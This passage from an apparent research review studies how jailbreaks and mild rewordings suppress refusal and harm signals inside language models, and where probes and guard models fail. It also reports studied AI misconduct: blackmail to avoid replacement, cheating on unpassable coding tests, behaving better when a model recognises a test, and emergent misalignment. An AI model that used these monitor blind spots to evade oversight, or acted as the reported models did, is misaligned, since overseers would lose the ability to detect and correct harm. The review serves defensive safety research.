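In an earlier study, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with failed rewordings that Swain and Dutta lack. They worked with the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and found a small set of refusal features that mattered for every type of harm (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama), along with separate harm features that mattered only for some types. Strongly turning down the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, so recognizing harm appears to drive refusal.

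The researchers then compared reworded harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests.

| Model | Outcome of the rewording | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | answered | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | answered | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | refused | 10% | 5% |

Refusal features lost about four times as much activity when the rewording succeeded as when it failed, so the losses in such experiments probably don't come only from changing the text or from how researchers select prompts.

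In Llama, the harm features hardly changed, which matches the toy model's assumption of a high harm reading and a weak safeguard. In Gemma, they fell by half, so the refusal features may have become less active partly because they had less input driving them. Yeo and colleagues did not measure suppressors, so their results show that refusal features lose activity but not how much of that loss is due to suppression.

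Their test of probes is useful for monitoring, although they designed it to track refusal. They trained two probes to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, one using only the refusal features and the other using a layer's full activations. They then ran both on reworded harmful requests that the model had answered. Because the model had not refused these requests, the researchers scored a probe as correct when it classed them as *harmless*. The probe on refusal features did so for 85% of them in Gemma and 66% in Llama. The probe on full activations did so for 52% in Gemma and 3% in Llama.

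That last figure is encouraging for monitoring because it means the full probe still classified 97% of the answered requests in Llama as harmful. If both probes were run on the same requests, the full probe detected harm while the other detected no refusal on at least 63% of them in Llama, though the guaranteed minimum in Gemma is only 33%. An alarm for a missing safety signal would be designed to detect this combination. However, the test set contained no harmless requests reworded in the same style, so the full probe may have been reacting to the style.

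Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar split by reading two places in the text. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, and measured the difference between the average activations of the two groups. They did this at the tokens of the request and again at the tokens that introduce the reply, with and without roleplay around the request. Their measure compares the two differences:

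retained signal = (difference under roleplay, measured along the plain difference) / (length of the plain difference)

If the plain difference has a length of 10 and 9 units of it remain under roleplay, the retained signal is 0.9. In three model families, when roleplay succeeded, the retained signal stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the reply. Where a comparison was possible, the retained signal was weaker for requests the model answered than for those it still refused.

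A probe that reads the request itself may therefore keep working when one that reads only the last tokens before the reply fails. The refusal features at the start of the reply could also weaken without any suppression. Attention heads move information there from the request, and if they moved less of it, those features would get too little input to activate strongly. A monitor that added up suppression would then detect little.

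*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* includes the kind of control that can separate these explanations. After the attack, a probe's harm score was as high on the requests the model now answered as on those it refused. When the researchers disabled part of the computation in a base model with no safety training, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while with a matched control it stayed at 64%. The paper concludes that the attack works through the model's general tendency to continue a text, not through suppression specific to safety. Some reworded requests could work the same way.

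### Backup features that stay silent

Some inactive features are backups. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched the same two chat models for sets of features whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests. They found 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, but 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the harmful requests for which they were supposedly critical.

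Zeroing inactive features along with active ones made the models answer more harmful requests. With both zeroed, Llama answered 70% of the 861 requests and Gemma answered 33%. When the researchers zeroed only the active features, those shares fell to 43% and 12%. Zeroing the active features probably let dormant ones switch on and take over part of their job, which researchers call the hydra effect. This would mean that the main refusal features had been suppressing their own backups, directly or indirectly.

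It is uncertain how many of these dormant features are real backups. In Llama, 74% of them became active at special tokens after the others were zeroed, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens every text. A language model processes text from left to right, so activity at that marker can't depend on a request that comes later. Yeo and colleagues excluded the marker from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large. In Gemma, the dormant features became active at a wider range of tokens, and some evidence suggests that they matter. When the researchers turned them up during a harmless question about meditation, the model first called meditation potentially harmful and, at higher strengths, refused to answer.

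A monitor that treats every inactive safety feature as a fault would raise false alarms about backups, since a healthy backup is inactive most of the time. Backups could also hide a fault, because the model may keep refusing after a main feature fails. It would then look safe in testing while having less protection in reserve. A backup that activates without the main feature could be a useful early warning, although nobody appears to have tested this.

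The two lines of work seem to disagree about how much backup there is. Swain and Dutta often broke refusal by zeroing one feature, while Prakash and colleagues needed whole sets of features. Depth may explain part of the difference. In Qwen3-8B, 52% of Swain and Dutta's candidates were in the last layer, so no backup in a later layer could respond. The dictionaries also differ, and Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A list of protective features and backups made with one dictionary may therefore not carry over to another.

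### When failed refusal comes with new activity

Swain and Dutta argue that a reworded request can succeed without activating anything harmful. If that were usual, ordinary monitors would have little to detect. But Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, found plenty of new activity when a model failed to refuse. They sorted sparse autoencoder features into groups that respond to similar texts (270 groups in Gemma2-2B) and had a language model describe what each group does. They then compared the model's replies when it refused harmful requests with its replies when it complied.

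Some groups were weaker when refusal failed, as the suppression account predicts. The largest reported drop was in a group labeled "Legal-Moral Evaluation", but groups labeled "Illicit Behaviour Processing" and "Concrete Action Processing" were stronger. A classifier using both kinds of change, and changes in which groups were active together, separated failed from successful refusals with average AUROCs of 0.992 in Gemma2-2B and 0.990 in Gemma2-9B-IT.

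Sun and colleagues measured activity over the tokens of the finished reply, which limits what their results can show about the cause of the failure. A model writing out instructions for a crime will have features for crime and concrete actions active, whatever caused it to start. The new activity may therefore be a consequence of the failure, and a safeguard could still have been suppressed first. The results also don't show that a monitor could predict the failure before the reply begins.

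In one intervention, the researchers strengthened up to three of the weakened groups and weakened up to three of the strengthened ones, which raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate from 38.3% to 98.6% on one set of harmful requests. Because they made both changes at once, it is also unclear from this experiment whether the lost activity or the new activity mattered more. Gemma2-2B is again a base model, although the detector did about as well on the larger chat model.

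A signal that appears during the reply is still useful to an operator. A monitor that reads activations token by token could stop a harmful answer partway through, without identifying which safety feature was suppressed. A classifier that reads the text could do the same. Sun and colleagues compared their detector with methods based on the model's word probabilities and on altered prompts, but not with such a classifier. A check for suppressed features would be most useful before the reply begins, when there is no harmful text to read.

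## Do monitors fail on the same requests as the model?

The obvious signal for a monitor to use before a reply begins is the harm reading, which measures how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. If this reading stays high when the model fails to refuse, a monitor can catch what the model's own safeguard missed, but if it falls along with the refusal, the monitor and the model will miss the same requests. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support both possibilities, partly because they test different kinds of request and take readings at different tokens.

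### Separate readings of harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provided the best-known evidence for the hopeful view in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply. The second token belongs to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. The model has processed the whole request by both tokens, so the activations at either could hold a summary of it.

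The researchers located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. Just before the reply, both were closer to the opposite cluster, so requests grouped by whether the model refused them. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to track harm, while those just before the reply seem to track refusal.

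Another explanation is that both positions track harm and the model misjudges the exceptions at the second position. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations of a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, either push made the model refuse, so the two directions affect refusal similarly but differ in how they affect the model's assessment of harm.

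The researchers built a monitor called Latent Guard on the first position. It compares a request's activation x with the average for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones:

score = average over layers of [cos(x, harmful average) − cos(x, harmless average)]

The term cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If x has a similarity of 0.7 to the harmful average and 0.5 to the harmless one at every layer, the score is 0.2. Latent Guard flags any request that scores above zero. On persuasively worded requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, was 17.8% accurate. The harm signal stayed largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful requests, much as it partly survives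 when someone edits refusal out of the model.

### The same request, asked more softly

Karne asked whether such monitors work on requests that the model answers. A language model rewrote the 647 harmful requests so that each had a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. In one example, the blunt version asks for a plan to rob an old woman, and the indirect version asks how a character in a story might take financial advantage of an elderly neighbor. Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% of the sets, and the other judged that they did in 100%.

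Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones when given eight tries at each. Karne graded the replies against the original wording, because an indirect request might be a milder one that the model is right to answer. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and 297 of these received at least one reply that two automated graders both rated harmful.

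Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chats. On the indirect versions, all the internal monitors did far better on requests the model refused.

| Internal monitor | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Four text guards, separate models that read only the request, caught between 4% and 55% of the answered requests. Their results were similar with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered more of the indirect versions (482).

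The harm readings help explain the gap. Karne measured harm along a harm direction and refusal along a refusal direction, each in standard deviations of the same reading on harmless chats.

| Version | Harm reading, answered | Harm reading, refused | Refusal reading, answered | Refusal reading, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | +1.5 | +4.9 | +2.9 | +8.3 |
| Direct | +1.5 | +3.9 | +3.1 | +7.5 |
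| Indirect | +1.2 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +6.3 |

Latent Guard's threshold is +2.1 on the harm scale, above the average answered request and below the average refused one. These averages compare different requests. A cleaner comparison uses the 284 requests that the model refused in their blunt and direct versions but answered in their indirect version. Switching from the direct to the indirect version lowered their harm reading by 2.4 and their refusal reading by 5.0.

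Softer wording therefore weakens the signal that should drive refusal, as in the last row of the toy model. The refusal reading falls more than the harm reading, but the two scales have different units and refusal could depend steeply on harm, so the larger fall does not necessarily mean that something else is suppressing refusal.

However, the harm reading doesn't disappear. Half of the answered indirect requests score above a threshold that only 10% of harmless chats exceed, and 24% score above the threshold that only 1% exceed. A weak harm reading doesn't obviously explain why the model answered that 24%. About a third of the refused indirect requests score below the 1% threshold, so refusal must depend on more than this one reading.

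### Stacking monitors, and retraining one

Karne also tried all 21 pairs of seven monitors on the 344 requests. The best single monitor, a text guard, missed 153 of them. The best pair missed 108, but each monitor in the pair had its own 1% false-alarm budget, which raised the combined rate to 1.8%. At that rate, the best single monitor would have missed 116.

When two monitors shared a budget of 1% and either could raise an alarm, no pair did better than the best monitor alone. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for one pair, which missed 133 requests. All seven monitors together missed 184. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. Anthropic found that its probe and text classifier make different mistakes. That may still hold for ordinary attacks, but the difference offers less protection against mild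 wording.

A steering experiment suggests that text guards share the weakness because they use bluntness as evidence of harm. Karne computed the average difference between the activations of a text guard, Qwen3Guard, on blunt and indirect requests. Adding this difference to the guard's activations while it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of equal size had no effect. A difference computed the same way from blunt and indirect versions of *harmless* requests raised the share to 96%.

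Retraining can largely correct this. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on indirect requests from the rest that the model had answered, again with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats.

| Training data | Answered requests caught | False alarms on indirectly worded harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
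| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% |

For the guard in the third row, only the harmful training examples were worded indirectly, so it learned to flag indirect wording. Adding harmless examples at all three levels mostly fixed this. But the retrained guard flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4%. A guard trained with a different version of the method flagged half as many of these questions but caught fewer persuasively worded requests.

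This result shows that the text of an indirect request usually contains enough information to identify it as harmful. It doesn't show that Gemma's activations contain that information, because Karne did not retrain any of the internal monitors this way. Someone should try it, since a probe trained on all three levels would take no more compute to run than the ones that failed.

### A judgment of the request, or a plan to refuse it

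Even a monitor that catches many harmful requests may be reading the model's own decision. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a monitor's score as a mixture:

score = a × (judgment of the request) + b × (plan to refuse) + noise

The judgment depends on the request's content, and the plan is how likely the model is to refuse it. Models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a monitor that reads only the plan can do very well in an ordinary test. But it can't catch a harmful request that the model has no tendency to refuse. The scores alone aren't enough to calculate a and b, because the plan also depends on the request.

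Mishra and colleagues got around this by comparing models that disagree. They took the prompts that one model refused and another answered, and measured how well each model's monitor picked out that model's own refusals:

disagreement statistic = (AUROC for model A) + (AUROC for model B) − 1

An invented example with four prompts shows how it works.

| Prompt | Refused by | Score shared by both monitors | Score that follows B's plan |
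|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose both monitors give the shared score, as they would if each judged only the request. Pairing each of A's refusals with each of B's gives four pairs, and A's refusal scores higher in three. The AUROC is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so the statistic is 0. Now suppose B's monitor instead gives the scores in the last column. B's refusal then scores higher in all four pairs, so B's AUROC is 1 and the statistic rises to 0.75.

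A value near zero means the monitor carries little information specific to its own model's decision, but it doesn't rule out a plan that all the models share. For reference, Mishra and colleagues used a measure that almost entirely reflects a model's plan, the probability that its reply begins with a typical refusal word. This measure scored between 0.45 and 0.49.

Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open chat models with 38 readers, which are classifiers that differ in their method, their training data and which of the two tokens they read. Latent Guard's statistic was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different information, without relying on one of their weaker steps. Zhao and colleagues had collected harmful requests that models "accept" by removing the template markers after the request. When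 Mishra and colleagues repeated this, it mostly made the replies incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, the number of supposedly accepted requests rose from 39 to 226, but the share that the model had actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

Mishra and colleagues next tested whether the more independent reading is also more useful. They assembled 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, reworded so that many of the harmful ones looked innocent and the harmless ones looked suspicious. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused.

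| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median of 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe trained on 4,000 examples, end of the request | 32% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings, same examples | 33% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

At the end of the request, the probe did no better than the model's own refusal or a sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers that a small separate model computes to summarize a text. Just before the reply, Latent Guard beat refusal in 12 of the 15 models and lost in none, with a median gain of about 7 percentage points.

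That gain is less useful than it looks, because readers built deliberately as refusal directions did equally well at the same position, catching 40% to 45%. Training a linear probe there on more examples of harm also made it worse than the model's refusal, as its scores followed the model's decision less closely. If the probe had been judging harm, it should have improved. Of the 38 readers, every one that clearly beat refusal had a disagreement statistic of at least 0.25.

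The extra catches must come from prompts that the researchers counted as answered. They identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses replies that decline in other words. Another language model checked the replies to 135 prompts counted as answered, taken from three of the models, and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitized or unrecognized refusals. Much of the gain may therefore come from counting refusals more accurately, although a small sample of the flagged prompts included some that the model had fully answered.

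### Why the 2025 result looked better

In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the harm reading seemed to survive rewording only when they used a different threshold. When they set it using plainly worded harmless prompts, a probe at the end of the request flagged 72% of the persuasively worded requests that the model had answered, but also 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. The probe was reacting partly to the style, which may also explain the high detection rate in Yeo and colleagues' experiment with Llama.

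The threshold also explains much of Latent Guard's apparent advantage over Llama Guard 3. Persuasive wording barely changes how well Llama Guard 3 ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but it pushes most harmful requests' scores below the threshold. Of the requests it flagged in plain wording, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% when they were reworded persuasively. When Mishra and colleagues gave both monitors the same false-alarm rate on reworded prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful requests than Latent Guard did when applied at the end of the request.

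Models refused only about 5% of the persuasively worded requests, while most of the internal monitors caught more, up to 26% when reading at the end of the request. In all 15 models, a probe trained on 4,000 examples also separated these requests from harmless ones better than the classifier on sentence embeddings did. The harm reading therefore seems to add information, although most of the requests still get through.

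These tests may underestimate production monitors. Each reader used a single token, whereas Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's probes combine scores from many tokens. But Karne's attention probe also used many tokens, and it missed 78% of the indirect requests that the model answered.

### When the harm reading survives

The clearest case of a monitor catching requests that the model fails to refuse is prefilling, where the attacker supplies the opening words of the reply. Prefilling doesn't change anything the model computed while reading the request, so a monitor can still flag the request from those computations. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that a probe on the last token before the reply flagged every attacked request in its test, with no false alarms on ordinary instructions. In one of the models, the attack had cut refusals from 100% to 3%.

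The probe's perfect score depended on easy examples. It gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests worded like its training data, but only 0.49 to those worded differently. Softer wording can therefore still weaken the probe, although a prefilled reply can't. The probe also flagged 12% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and training it on more varied harmful requests raised that rate to 64%.

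An alarm for a *missing* safety signal would probably fail on this attack if it read only the prompt. The attack also leaves the refusal signal before the reply unchanged, so both readings would look normal. An ordinary alarm on the harm reading is better suited to this attack.

For attacks that change the request itself, the result depends on the method. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm at the end of the request and refusal just before the reply for three types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B.

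| Type of attack | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | stays high | falls |
| Automated rewriting of the request | falls | stays high |
| Hiding the request in computer code | falls | falls |

The first row is the case Zhao and colleagues hoped for, and it matches the roleplay results Chowdhury and colleagues found in three model families. In the second, the refusal reading is high but the model answers anyway, as the fine-tuned model described earlier did. In the third, a monitor that reads the prompt has little to detect.

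Chua and colleagues also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The signals became strong again for the first two types of attack and moderately strong for the third. A monitor that keeps running during the reply could therefore catch some requests that looked harmless at first.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested many types of attack on seven chat models and found a more general decline in the harm reading. In most of the models, successful attacks lowered the reading at the end of the request. The size of the decline did not predict how often an attack worked. The decline was generally smaller when they derived the harm direction from all the tokens of a request instead of the last one, so which tokens researchers use may explain some of the disagreement with other studies.

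That study compares an attack with the plain request, so part of the fall could come from the extra text that an attack adds. Chowdhury and colleagues reduced this problem by using matched pairs, in which both requests have the same roleplay around them. This may be one reason they found a stronger harm signal.

Ball and colleagues also tested how much the attacks depend on the fall in the harm component. For each type of attack, they averaged the change it made to the model's activations, then subtracted that average while the model processed successful attacks of other types. In Vicuna 13B, only 2% of the attacks still worked. When they removed the harm component from the change before subtracting it, 48% still worked, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random change of the same size. Most of the subtraction's effect in that model therefore came from reversing the fall in the harm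 component. In MPT 7B, removing the harm component made almost no difference, with 7% of attacks still working instead of 5%, so those attacks must depend on something else.

### Undriven or suppressed?

For mildly worded requests, the evidence points mainly to a harm reading that is too weak. About three-quarters of the indirect requests that Gemma answered had a harm reading below the 1% alarm line. This is the closest available estimate of how many failures have a harm reading too weak for a monitor to detect, and it covers only one model and one type of rewording. Karne did not measure suppressors, so suppression could also have occurred in these requests.

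A weak harm reading explains much less about failures with personas and prefilled replies, because the reading stays high. Those failures could come from suppressed protective features, a harm signal that doesn't reach the start of the reply, or a general tendency to continue the text. No published study measures the harm reading, the suppressors and the protective features on the same answered requests, so nobody can yet say how many failures each cause explains.

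An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would take requests that a model refuses in plain wording but answers when reworded. On the reworded version, they would first restore only the harm reading, then only the suppressors, and finally both, to the levels seen with the plain wording. The toy model predicts a different pattern for each cause. Its plain request has a harm reading h of 3 and suppression s of 0.

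| Cause of the failure | h | s | Restore h only | Restore s only | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak harm reading | 0.8 | 0 | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Suppressed safeguard | 3 | 2 | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Some of each | 1.5 | 1 | answers | answers | refuses |

The researchers would need to restore the harm reading at the end of the request in one run and just before the reply in another. If the model refused again only in the second run, the harm reading was probably getting lost between the two positions.

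The repairs also need controls, because a large enough push along the harm direction makes a model refuse almost anything. Each repair should go no further than the value for the plain request. Researchers should also test the repairs on harmless requests in the same style, which the model should still answer, and compare the repairs with random changes of equal size. Karne's 344 requests would be a good place to start, since the model refuses one version of each and answers another.

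## When the model drifts from its usual character

Some harmful replies come late in a conversation where no single message looks like an attack. For example, a lonely user who says they no longer want to talk to other people hasn't asked for anything dangerous, so a signal that measures harm may barely change. A signal that measures how closely the model keeps to the helpful character its developers trained it to play may fall instead.

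### One direction through 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this signal in three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and asked it 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. Another language model judged whether the replies were in character. For each character, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the replies, then searched for the directions along which these averages differed most.

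The main direction was almost the same in all three models. Evaluators and consultants were near one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters near the other. The default character, which the researchers call the Assistant, was almost at the end of this direction but somewhere in the middle of the others. They therefore defined an Assistant Axis by a subtraction much like the one that gives the refusal direction:

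v = (mean activation as the Assistant) − (mean activation as other characters)

The Assistant reading is how far an activation lies along v, where v is scaled to a length of 1. Much of the axis seems to predate chat training. Base models pushed toward the Assistant end completed "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist, and fewer spiritual callings.

### Conversations that cause drift

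Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four topics. The Assistant reading stayed in its usual range when the user wanted help with coding or writing. In all three models, it fell in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The reading depended mostly on the user's latest message rather than sliding slowly, as "drift" suggests. A numerical summary of that message, from a small separate model, predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reading had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists and explanations kept the reading high, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience lowered it. A monitor might therefore not need to keep much of the earlier conversation. But a probe on the axis may also add less to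 a text classifier than it first appears to, because the text of one message already predicts so much of the reading.

To test whether a low reading goes with harmful replies, the researchers opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a character and an unrelated question, then followed each with a harmful question from a set of 440. The correlation between the first reading and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, the rate depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

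A high reading is better evidence of safety than a low reading is of danger. An alarm on low readings would catch a model playing a demon, but it would also flag one playing an angel, and many conversations with users who only wanted comfort. The correlation comes from characters that the researchers assigned, and it could be different when a model drifts without being told to play a character.

### A floor under the signal

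Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping. Despite its name, it sets a floor under the Assistant reading. For an activation h and a floor τ, the new activation is

h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

If the reading v · h is above the floor τ, the second term is zero and h stays the same. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the reading up to τ.

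Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), h is (5, 0) and the floor is 4. The reading is 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is 1 below the floor, so the formula adds one unit of v and gives (5.6, 0.8). The new reading is 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 4. An activation with a reading of 6 would not change.

The researchers applied the floor in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The floor cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a harmful character, although Anthropic's summary of the work gives roughly 50%. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some.

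Without the floor, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so at least a quarter would still work after a 60% cut. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so new attacks might succeed more often.

They replayed several troubling conversations with the floor in place. In one, a simulated user became convinced they were awakening an artificial mind, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With the floor, Qwen answered the same messages more cautiously. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the floor, its reply noted the signs of serious distress.

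A normal reading doesn't guarantee that the safeguards have recovered. In one conversation without the floor, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the reading dropped. Ordinary questions about investing later brought the reading back to the Assistant's range. But when the user next made a harmful request, for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the runs.

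The level of the floor also matters for monitoring. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 replies, most of them from models playing a character. They report that the Assistant's average reading is also about there, which is puzzling because the Assistant sits at one end of the axis. If that is right, many ordinary replies fall below the floor and would trigger an alarm set at the same level. Nudging those replies upward seems to do little harm, but sending each one to a reviewer would be impractical.

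### Calm and blackmail

The Assistant Axis is at least close to a safety signal, since developers train the Assistant to be harmless. Other protective features may have no obvious connection to safety. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found one candidate in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vectors represent emotion concepts and don't imply that the model feels anything.

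The researchers then added or subtracted these vectors while the model acted as a company's email assistant. The vectors were only 5% as long as a typical activation. In the test, the model learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Against "calm" | 66% |
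| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% |

Calm had a similar effect on cheating. In seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 65% of the time when calm was strongly lowered and about 10% when it was strongly raised.

These results suggest that calm restrains blackmail, but subtracting a vector is different from switching a feature off. It can push the reading well below zero, and other features may respond to that. Subtracting the calm vector also makes words such as "desperate" more likely, so some of the extra blackmail could come from added desperation. An experiment that lowered calm while holding the desperate reading steady would help to separate the two effects.

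Nervousness is perhaps a better example of a feature that restrains dangerous behavior. When Sofroniew and colleagues lowered it, blackmail also became more common, and the model reasoned confidently, with few moral reservations. A monitor that checked only for a loss of calm could miss this behavior.

In the blackmail test, an alarm triggered by high desperate readings might have worked as well as one triggered by low calm readings. Across six versions of the prompt, those that led to more blackmail tended to have lower calm and higher desperate readings, though the pattern was imperfect. Reading the model's text would have been less reliable. In the coding tasks, lowering calm produced outbursts in capital letters, but in one example where the model cheated with desperation raised, its text showed no sign of desperation.

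Setting a minimum level for calm would also have a drawback, because raising calm made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't.

### Awareness of being tested

Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail test because the finished model recognized such tests too well to blackmail anyone. Recognizing a test may therefore hold back bad behavior, although this recognition is unrelated to whether the behavior is harmful.

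According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found before releasing the model in 2025 that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The researchers used steering to suppress these representations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that they steered with both sparse autoencoder features and vectors from contrasting statements, such as one that calls a scenario fiction and one that calls it real. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

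AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports a similar result for a 2026 model, in which misbehavior rose, especially cooperation with misuse. The effect may not be large in every model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but this has had only modest effects on behavior so far.

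A study of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gives clearer rates, although it edited the models' written reasoning instead of their features. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* reports that removing awareness of the test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and that adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

An alarm that goes off when the model's test-awareness feature is inactive would be useless in deployment, where usually nothing activates the feature because nobody is testing the model. During a safety test, an active feature suggests that the model may behave worse in real use. Testers can then suppress the feature and run the test again.

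### A warning from a feature that rises

Emergent misalignment occurs when a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, and the model becomes malicious on unrelated topics. OpenAI's work on it provides an example of the more familiar kind of warning, a rise in feature activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen on 44 open-ended questions, then steered with the top 1,000 to see which affected behavior.

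The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o malicious, and lowering it made the misaligned versions behave better. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

The feature also gave an early warning. Its activity had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misbehavior appeared in the tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Like the audits for missing refusal, this check compares a changed model with a reference model. It indicates that training has gone wrong, but not which reply will be harmful.

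Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they rose, so this search could not find any that fell. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the features that fell most and found many for explanations and practical advice. The feature with the largest drop, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is usually very active at the marker that opens each of the model's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the replies incoherent.

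Lowering the helpful features in the original model was much less effective at causing misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona drives misalignment while the helpful features protect against it. This resembles the brain circuits in which releasing a cell from inhibition does little unless something also excites it. A drop in the assistant persona feature would be an ambiguous warning on its own, because the feature may also drop when a model only becomes whimsical, as GPT-4o did when researchers steered against it.

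In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same two-sided change in four open models. They fine-tuned each model on bad advice and, separately, on good advice about the same subject, which helps rule out changes that any fine-tuning would cause. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were more active in the misaligned versions, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active. Strengthening some of the weakened features substantially reduced misalignment.

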